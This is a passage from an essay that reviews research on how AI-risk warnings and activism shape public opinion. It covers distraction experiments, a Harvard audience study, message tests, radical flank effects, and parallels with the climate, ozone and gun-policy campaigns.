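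Altman's promise is one of the clearest cases of a public appeal changing what a leading company said it would do. But evaluators don't slow a company down unless someone acts on what they find. The second proposal would affect the pace directly, but it is the one no company can carry out alone. The Future of Life Institute described the same competition problem in 2023, when it guessed that the companies would welcome a pause if their rivals paused too. Trazzi's marchers had also asked company leaders for a conditional commitment. This doesn't show that Amodei was listening to them, since what he says AI can now do would be reason enough to write the essay.

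In 2023 the White House press secretary laughed at a claim about extinction but assured reporters that the government had a process for dealing with AI's risks. By 14 September 2026, Trump had rejected the idea of guardrails on AI, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026), even though the people asking for restraint were insiders who understood the technology. Two weeks later, however, he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies.

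The outside campaigners wanted more than Amodei had offered. After world leaders discussed the race to superintelligence at the United Nations that month, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. Meanwhile, insiders have begun to warn local politicians. On 5 October, people from AI companies and others who had recently left them testified about the technology's risks before the New York City Council, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take up safety...* (October 2026).

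## Experiments and before-and-after studies of AI warnings

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of progress in AI, which is rarely possible using the record of letters, books and protests. Researchers randomly choose some people to read a warning, give others something different or nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are chosen at random, the warning must have caused any difference in their answers that is larger than chance would explain. The few researchers who have run such experiments on AI warnings have mostly varied which danger the message describes, and have hardly ever varied how angry it sounds.

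### The charge of distraction

The largest set of experiments tests a complaint that comes mainly from AI ethics, the field that studies harm AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Many of its researchers see AI safety as a rival for money and attention. They say that speculative talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now, and that this suits the companies responsible. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues made this argument in reply to the pause letter. Three months later the editors of Nature, whom *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar line, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It thought fears for human existence were exaggerated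 and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

This complaint predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports an interview in which one academic said that the vivid stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books were easy to talk about, but that this didn't make the scenarios they described the greatest risk.

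AI ethics and AI safety need not be rivals. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does today can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. It is also unclear how far disagreements about AI are moral. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Those camps aren't the same as ethics and safety, but if the two fields disagree for similar reasons, evidence could settle part of their dispute.

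*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment in AI, and the second is that those effects distract from present harm. Each claim is open to doubt. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and even if the fear did attract investment, more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias.

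"Distract" can also mean two things. A reader who worries about extinction may worry less about bias or lost jobs, or a parliament, newspaper or foundation may spend time and money on extinction that it would otherwise have spent on present harm. An experiment on individual readers can test only the first effect.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly divided into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits,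 while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

The existential headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such warnings distracted people from immediate harms, the same readers should have rated those harms lower than people who had not read the headlines. The table shows how the existential headlines affected those ratings.

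| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce a few apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it counts against the charge. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the charge, and it narrowly missed significance, with a corrected P value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one from each category.

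These results make it hard to believe that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves less for bias. But distraction means attending to one danger instead of another, and participants could rate both dangers highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in some of the experiments to rank outcomes or sign a petition, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. They report no later interviews, so nobody knows how long even the small effects lasted. By 2024 the participants had also seen a year of news about AI and extinction. If that news had already distracted them, it would have affected all four groups equally, so comparing the groups couldn't have detected it.

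Institutions may behave differently from readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction distract individuals from other harms, but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare what committees and funders worked on before and after the open letters of 2023. President Biden's executive order that year dealt with civil rights and jobs as well as dangerous models, so concern about one kind of harm didn't exclude the other. But we can't know what the order would have said about civil rights if nobody had mentioned extinction.

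### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines convey little of an argument, whereas Nate Soares had about an hour to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He talked for 13 minutes, answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand and asked, for instance, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better.

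*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views at the start and end of the event. About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. The main analysis covers the 89 people whose two sets of answers Kestin and Soares could match. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people giving a higher answer the second time, six a lower one, and 54 the same one. The share who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

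The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only six points. The difference is partly because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median could therefore only stay the same or move by a whole step.

People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
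|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups are small, though it is plausible that an argument has most effect on people who haven't heard it before. Sixty per cent of 15 is nine people, and the fall among self-described experts comes from two of the ten. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, though they admit that the evidence for any downward trend is weak. The other eight experts didn't change their views, perhaps because they had already heard the arguments. The order of the questions is also a problem, because the audience described their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed her mind might well decide that she had known very little beforehand, which would produce some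 of the pattern by itself.

The study's most serious weakness is that it has no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people who changed their answer tended to move up, in the proportion observed, than if they were equally likely to move either way. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be a fluke, but the calculation doesn't show what caused it. People who have just spent an hour listening to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Others may change their answer simply because they are answering the same question a second time. If the talk had been oversubscribed, the organisers could have allocated seats by lottery and also surveyed the people who didn't get one. Without such a comparison, we can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from these other effects.

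The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death. The audience's median estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question. At the start, 93% agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A sceptical audience might respond quite differently. Another 40 people answered the first survey but can't be matched to an answer in the second. If some of them left early because the talk annoyed them, the result leaves out the people the talk persuaded least.

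Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, and his organisation campaigns for an international halt. He therefore had an interest in finding that the event had worked, and he helped design the test. The paper discloses most of its limitations, and Kestin's counterarguments made the evening more balanced than an ordinary book talk. But before campaigners could rely on the result, an independent team would need to repeat the study with another speaker and a control group, and survey the audience again some weeks later.

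### Leading with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and three colleagues argue that campaigners should reach people who have never thought about AI risk by describing harms they can picture in their own lives. The paper combines new survey data with older psychology research, and the two are not equally reliable.

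The most important new data come from a survey of 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. Respondents compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

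Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which did well however they were worded. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are only relative, however, so they can't show whether the best message would get anybody to act or whether the worst would fail to. The study had no group without a message, and participants were guessing what would move them. Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say on a theme. A single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three different sentences about extinction might have done better. The focus groups also raise doubts about jobs as a cause. People cared a great deal about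 their work but rarely saw it as a political question, since they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after the open letters, but searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply in August 2025, when the press reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. Searches measure curiosity better than support, and Trippenbach and colleagues call them a limited guide.

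The proposed explanations for why warnings of extinction do so badly are borrowed from psychology. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of death defend their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. People also underestimate exponential growth, so they may not see why AI could become dangerous quickly. And they remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is difficult with a machine takeover.

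Trippenbach and colleagues call this application of the theories "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms work this way for AI. Terror management theory is the weakest of the three. Many Labs 4, in which psychologists at multiple laboratories tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments, didn't find the expected effect. The theory also fits the paper's data badly, because the public wanted to read about a teenager's suicide, which is also a reminder of death. Personal relevance explains this better, since a parent can imagine a child's death much more easily than human extinction.

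A British trial supports the finding about extinction. In its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab wrote that there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It proposed to test whether people exposed to different AI harms would sign a petition or join a group. In March 2026 the group reported a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

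Extinction therefore came last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods. Jobs came first in the United States, while the winning theme in Britain was one the American test had left out. Social Change Lab also warned in its application that messages which succeed in a survey may fail in a real campaign. Neither test examined how to persuade officials, which was one purpose of the 2023 extinction statement, and a message that doesn't move most voters may still interest a prime minister.

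The usual objection to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is that a campaign about jobs and children will win laws only on those subjects. Anton Leicht has the same worry about any broad movement. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that public pressure might lead only to "shallow interventions", such as age limits on chatbots, and that the industry could dismiss it as moral panic. They hope anger over a suicide would instead lead to testing before release, independent audits, and liability for companies. Regulators could then use the same powers against more dangerous systems. They cite as a precedent how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became one environmental agenda.

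Whether this works depends on the remedy. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. They found that 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, which would not help prevent a loss of control over AI systems. But 70% wanted major financial penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Liability could therefore cover both kinds of harm without losing much support, though legislators would have to write the law broadly enough to include both. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether reading about children makes people more willing to regulate the most powerful models.

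Hoes and Gilardi's results make the choice between campaigning on immediate harms and campaigning on extinction less stark. If reading about extinction doesn't reduce concern about immediate harms, a campaigner can start with the harm chatbots can do to children and move on to extinction without weakening the concern she has already raised. Listeners who accept the first message might still not accept the second, but this would be fairly easy to test by presenting the two in sequence.

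### Parties and messengers

Message tests have so far provided little evidence about politicisation. In the American comparison of 18 messages, those about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This suggests that a campaign could describe the same technology as a security problem to one audience and a threat to children to another. But a difference in what people find compelling doesn't show that a message increases disagreement between the parties.

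Toscano and Stone came closest to testing party cues. They described a hypothetical candidate for Congress to each participant, randomly varying the candidate's party (Republican or Democrat) and position. The three positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, and granting faster permits for power plants that supply data centres. Participants said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

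Support for liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Republican candidates who favoured limiting state regulation lost support among voters aligned with either party in the 17 states where Trump had done best, but Republican-aligned voters preferred such candidates in the states where he had done worst.

People are poor judges of how they would vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, and a real candidate has many positions. The Institute for Family Studies had also campaigned against limiting state regulation, though random assignment protects the comparison to some extent. The larger problem for anyone worried about partisanship is that the experiment tests how a policy changes people's view of a candidate, while John Zaller's theory is about how a leader's endorsement changes their view of a policy. To test that theory, researchers would describe the same safety law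 to all participants, tell some that Trump supports it and others that leading Democrats do, and see whether the party gap widens. There appears to be no published test of this kind on AI safety.

The same survey comes closest to comparing tones. Toscano and Stone showed participants quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", while 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is working against ordinary people and helping to install a rich and powerful elite. The two men made different claims, and agreeing that engineers should be moral takes much less conviction, so the gap may not be due to tone. Hawley's attack still won more agreement than the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's praise of AI as a moral obligation, which 32% agreed with.

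### A fair test of tone

No known published experiment gives comparable audiences a measured and a combative version of the same argument about AI. Hoes and Gilardi deliberately kept the style constant. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* presented each theme in several styles, including appeals to consensus and emotional stories, but didn't compare calm messages with angry ones. Kestin and Soares studied one speaker using one style. The dispute between quiet and confrontational advocates therefore rests on other evidence.

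Asking people which tone they prefer wouldn't show which tone works best. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate study in which people said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But urgent instructions worked better when the researchers tested the messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users, in a randomised trial that LSE says they ran with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. This is a good reason to measure what people do, but it isn't evidence for confrontation, because an urgent message need not accuse anybody.

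A fair test of tone would present the same argument and demand in a measured version and a combative one. Both might argue, for example, that AI companies can't yet control what they are building and that the law should require independent tests before release. The versions would be equally long, give the same facts and name the same companies, but the measured one might call the companies' decisions "unwise" and the combative one "a disgrace". If only the combative version accused the companies of lying, readers might respond to that extra claim instead of the tone. The researchers could check beforehand by asking a separate group whether the versions differed in tone and made the same claims.

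A control group would read something unrelated. Without this group, a five-point lead for the measured version could mean that it had won people over or that the combative version had put them off. Participants would state their party before reading. Afterwards they would say whether they supported the law and how much it would affect their vote, and they could sign a real petition. They would also give their opinion of moderate experts who want the same law, because a combative message could help or damage those experts whatever its effect on support for the law. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later.

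Each of the existing studies is too small to detect a difference of five percentage points between Republicans and Democrats in the effect of tone. Suppose about half of participants support the law, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. To detect a five-point difference in support between two versions of the message, they would need about 1,570 readers for each version, or roughly 3,100 in all. Testing whether that effect differs by five points between the parties means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. That takes about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or 12,500 altogether, before adding the control group. If 30% of them failed to return after a month, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 18,000. Varying the messenger as well, say between a scientist and a protester, would raise the number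 again.

Trevor Levin's concern is how a busy congressional aide judges a stranger, which even a perfect survey of voters would not show. To test this, researchers could send legislators' offices the same meeting request in one of the two tones, chosen at random, and count how many agreed to each version.

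## Evidence from climate, ozone and other campaigns

Other movements argued about tactics long before AI safety advocates did, and researchers have studied some of those movements closely. This research bears on whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones, and on why some issues come to divide political parties while others don't.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Social Change Lab, he found that white groups gave moderate organisations more money as other civil rights groups became more radical. But it is hard to tell from donations alone which change caused the other, because activists may turn to extreme tactics when a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention and money.

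Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Each participant read about one group, whose tactics and demands the researchers varied separately, and then about a moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either kinder farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

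The table shows how the first group's tactics affected opinions of the moderate group.

| Rating of the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (1 to 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support (out of 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification with the group (out of 100) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act for it (out of 100) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

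The moderate group's gains in support were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderate group gained. The moderate group apparently gained because it contrasted with the radical one. After reading about radical tactics, participants thought the moderate group's own tactics less radical and identified with it more. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

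Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. They made participants identify with that group slightly more in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate one. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from what activists do than from their stated aims, which activists word to make themselves look good.

This matters for AI because its confrontational wing mostly makes extreme demands by lawful means, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does in calling for a worldwide ban. If the results carry over, calling for a ban won't make a licensing law more popular by comparison, contrary to the popular version of the Overton window. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics that helped moderate groups in the experiments, but Stop AI also makes an extreme demand. In both experiments, the moderate group gained less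 when the other group's demands and tactics were both radical than when only its tactics were. The gain was 0.05 points instead of 0.42 for animal rights, and 2.6 instead of 5.1 for climate, though those differences could be due to chance.

The design of the experiments also favoured a contrast between the two groups. Participants read about them within minutes of each other, and no opponent claimed that they were really the same. No one read about the moderate group alone, so the results show that a moderate group does better alongside a violent group than alongside a peaceful one, but not that it does better than it would by itself.

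### A week on the motorway

Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, blocked the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022. Social Change Lab's researchers knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November. After the protests, 1,415 of them answered again. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in Nature Sustainability in 2024.

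Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, an increase that Social Change Lab equates to 1.75 million people. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but this can explain only part of the rise. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by an average of 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

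Even that third depends on awareness having caused the support. A United Nations climate conference ran from 6 to 18 November, so people who followed the news that fortnight probably heard more about every environmental group. Social Change Lab answers that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which news of the conference should also have raised. This is a good reply, but the result is discouraging for the campaign, because greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was, if anything, associated with slightly less support for climate policies, though the link was not statistically significant.

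There were also signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil was associated with stronger support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with weaker support among those who didn't. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people's overall answers, but they could not confirm it in how each person's answers changed over the fortnight.

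The best evidence against a radical flank effect comes from a preregistered experiment in France, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*. Its 8,001 participants either read about one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the five groups were about equal, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the American experiments. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) accept that experiments have supported the effect, but think surveys around real events support it only "to a very small extent".

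Social Change Lab cautions that the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. Friends of the Earth had the support of about half the British public and had been campaigning for half a century before Just Stop Oil's motorway protests. No AI safety group is nearly as well known. Voters who hear that "AI protesters" have blocked a door may not know of any other group to compare them with, and Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could convince the public that they are separate.

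### Attention without sympathy

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on protests that people saw as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. These protests consistently reduced support for the movements that used them. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, so the result doesn't depend on disliking the left. In five of the six experiments, people who reacted badly to the protest also became less supportive of the cause itself. Psyciencia, a psychology site, puts the total number of participants at 3,399 and reports that the protests put off existing supporters as well as neutral observers.

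The dilemma is that the tactics that reduce public support also get press attention and put pressure on institutions. James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, thinks the experiments leave out the effect of press attention. The researchers showed every participant a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about a march (*Feinberg et al., 2020*).

Ozden's objection works only if disruptive protest is better than no protest, even if it is less persuasive than a march. In a hypothetical case, a march reaches one million people and wins over 2% of them, gaining 20,000 supporters, while a blockade reaches 20 million and wins over 0.5%, gaining 100,000. If the blockade instead put off 0.5% of the people who heard about it, it would lose 100,000 supporters.

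The French experiment allowed that comparison because it had a control group. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The experiment also provided some of the research that the psychologist Martijn van Zomeren had called for when he told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the American findings still had to be tested in other cultural and political contexts.

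According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and his colleagues described moderate or extreme protests to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests could turn people against the protesters, but the researchers found no evidence that the protests reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. But a study of 511 people could easily miss a small loss of support that an experiment on 8,001 would detect.

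Just Stop Oil drew heavy press coverage during its three-year campaign, but often for its disruption rather than for climate change. In April 2023, the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a march hundreds of times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, yet Just Stop Oil got more coverage that month. Berglund and colleagues examined the subject labels that Factiva, a news database, gave to articles mentioning Just Stop Oil. Civil unrest was the most common label, followed by crime, and tennis was almost as common as climate change because protesters had disrupted Wimbledon. The Daily Mail used the term "eco-zealots" in 792 of its 2,506 articles about the group. However, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change in July 2023, compared with an average of 157, so some people who read only the sports pages came across the subject.

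The protests did little to raise awareness of climate change, which was already very high, but they brought more attention to new oil and gas licences and made politicians say where they stood. They did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's target of net zero emissions. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests because the government had met its demand. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour had promised to issue no new licences, but it had other reasons for doing so. Five of the group's activists also received long prison sentences, of between four and five years, in July 2024.

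Ozden's organisation has drawn a similar lesson from Insulate Britain, whose members blocked the M25 in the autumn of 2021 to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. In its view, people can dislike a group intensely and still talk more about what the group wants. But gas prices were rising steeply that autumn, which would have started conversations about insulation even without the protests.

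These British cases suggest that disruption helps a specific, little-known demand more than a famous problem. AI is already well known, so a disruptive protest is unlikely to make more people aware of it, but it might make a minister answer a question about a missing safety report. PauseAI's British branch got much the same result by holding a lawful mock trial over its complaint about Google, at far less risk to its reputation and its members' liberty.

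### Why climate change divided Americans

American opinion on climate change was once less partisan. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s Gallup still found Republicans and Democrats only a few percentage points apart on whether global warming had begun. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported that the gap had grown to more than 30 points by 2008. Disruptive climate protest can't explain the widening gap, since Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil did not yet exist.

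One explanation is opposition from industry. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions, and conservative think tanks spread doubts about the science. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of such messages. Arguments for action based on economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship or public health had little or no effect on people's beliefs about climate change when they appeared beside a message of denial. The denial message reduced belief, especially among conservatives. Tests of messages about AI may therefore be misleading if participants don't also hear the opposing side.

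Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think this account neglects politicians. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they analysed more than 8,000 news stories and found that coverage became more partisan as climate change became more prominent. Democratic leaders appeared more often than Republican ones, and their message was more consistent. A later paper, *Party Cues in the News*, linked messages from Democrats to later rises in scepticism among Republican voters. Many Republicans may therefore have formed their views in reaction to people they disliked, such as Al Gore, before their own leaders gave a clear signal. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but some other event could have caused both the Democratic messages and the rise in scepticism.

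An issue may be most vulnerable to politicisation before people have taken sides. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*, a study of opinion during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that hostility to the other party politicised apparently neutral issues but had little effect on issues that were already politicised.

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, gave Republicans and Democrats the same statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about one based on the free market, such as innovative green technology. The researchers asked all of them how much they believed the statement.

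Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22% of Republicans who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least that much, against 55% of those who read about the free market. The proposed remedy made no difference to Democrats. But liberals who favoured gun control similarly tended to play down how often violent break-ins happened when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

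These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If about 30 Republicans read about each remedy, the real gap could plausibly be from 10 to 56 points. Outside experiments, people also hear about remedies from politicians they already trust or distrust. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes Chris Mooney of the Washington Post, who warned against assuming that praise for green technology would depolarise the issue.

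Later work by two of the same psychologists is closer to AI's situation. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) paired issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ with solutions that suited one side. In four experiments, people came to see the problem as less important when the solution clashed with their politics and more important when it matched. A partisan gap can therefore open because both sides shift, even if nobody has attacked the other side.

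These explanations are compatible. Companies opposed the remedies because of the expense, and found politicians and voters who disliked the same remedies for other reasons. But the explanations suggest different precautions for AI advocates. If the remedy is the main problem, it is a mistake to present the danger together with a proposal for a new federal regulator, and penalties enforced by courts might divide people less. If the messenger is the problem, it matters more who speaks first and whether someone from the other party joins in. If the industry runs a well-funded campaign of denial, careful wording won't help much. The AI industry is less united than the oil companies were, since the heads of some leading AI companies say publicly that the technology could kill everyone. But parts of the industry already spend heavily on elections.

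### The ozone treaty

Dislike of regulation can't be the full explanation, because in the 1980s a Republican president backed an international treaty that restricted a profitable industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the science for years, but many shoppers gave up spray cans, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

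In 1986 the CFC industry's main American lobby and DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the idea of international limits. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0.

Cheap substitutes made this easy for spray cans, which could use a pump or another gas, but much less so for refrigeration. As Edward Parson recounts in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), companies perfected many of the substitutes only after governments had begun to require cuts. DuPont had reason to expect that it could make the substitutes and charge more for them. It also preferred one international rule to an American law that would bind it but not its foreign competitors. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official estimates that the treaty would cost the United States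 about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mainly by preventing skin cancer.

It is less clear how much visible harm mattered. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and satellite images of it alarmed the public. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators set the hole aside because nobody had yet explained it. They acted largely on a forecast, which should encourage people who want governments to act on AI before a disaster. However, the forecast concerned a gas that scientists could measure in the air, with an effect on skin that doctors already understood.

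Some Republicans challenged the ban on CFCs in 1995, when Tom DeLay, a leader of the new House majority, proposed repealing it. By then manufacturers had invested in substitutes, and his proposal failed. A theory based on party leaders alone would have predicted more political conflict over the ban.

The ozone case is encouraging for modest laws on AI. A testing requirement costs a large developer little, and the company can still sell any model that passes. The comparison fits a halt to superintelligence much less well. Advocates can suggest specialised systems, such as those for medical research, as a substitute, but investors have valued AI companies on the prospect of machines that can do almost any job. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a chemical company, and it had no rival who thought that whoever kept making them would dominate the world.

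### Guns and organised opposition

American gun policy turned out differently. The leaders of the National Rifle Association (NRA) had grudgingly accepted much of the Gun Control Act of 1968, and in the mid-1970s they planned to move the headquarters to Colorado and concentrate on outdoor sports. At the 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, members voted them out and put Harlon Carter, an uncompromising opponent of gun control, in charge. Three years later the NRA made its first presidential endorsement, of Ronald Reagan.

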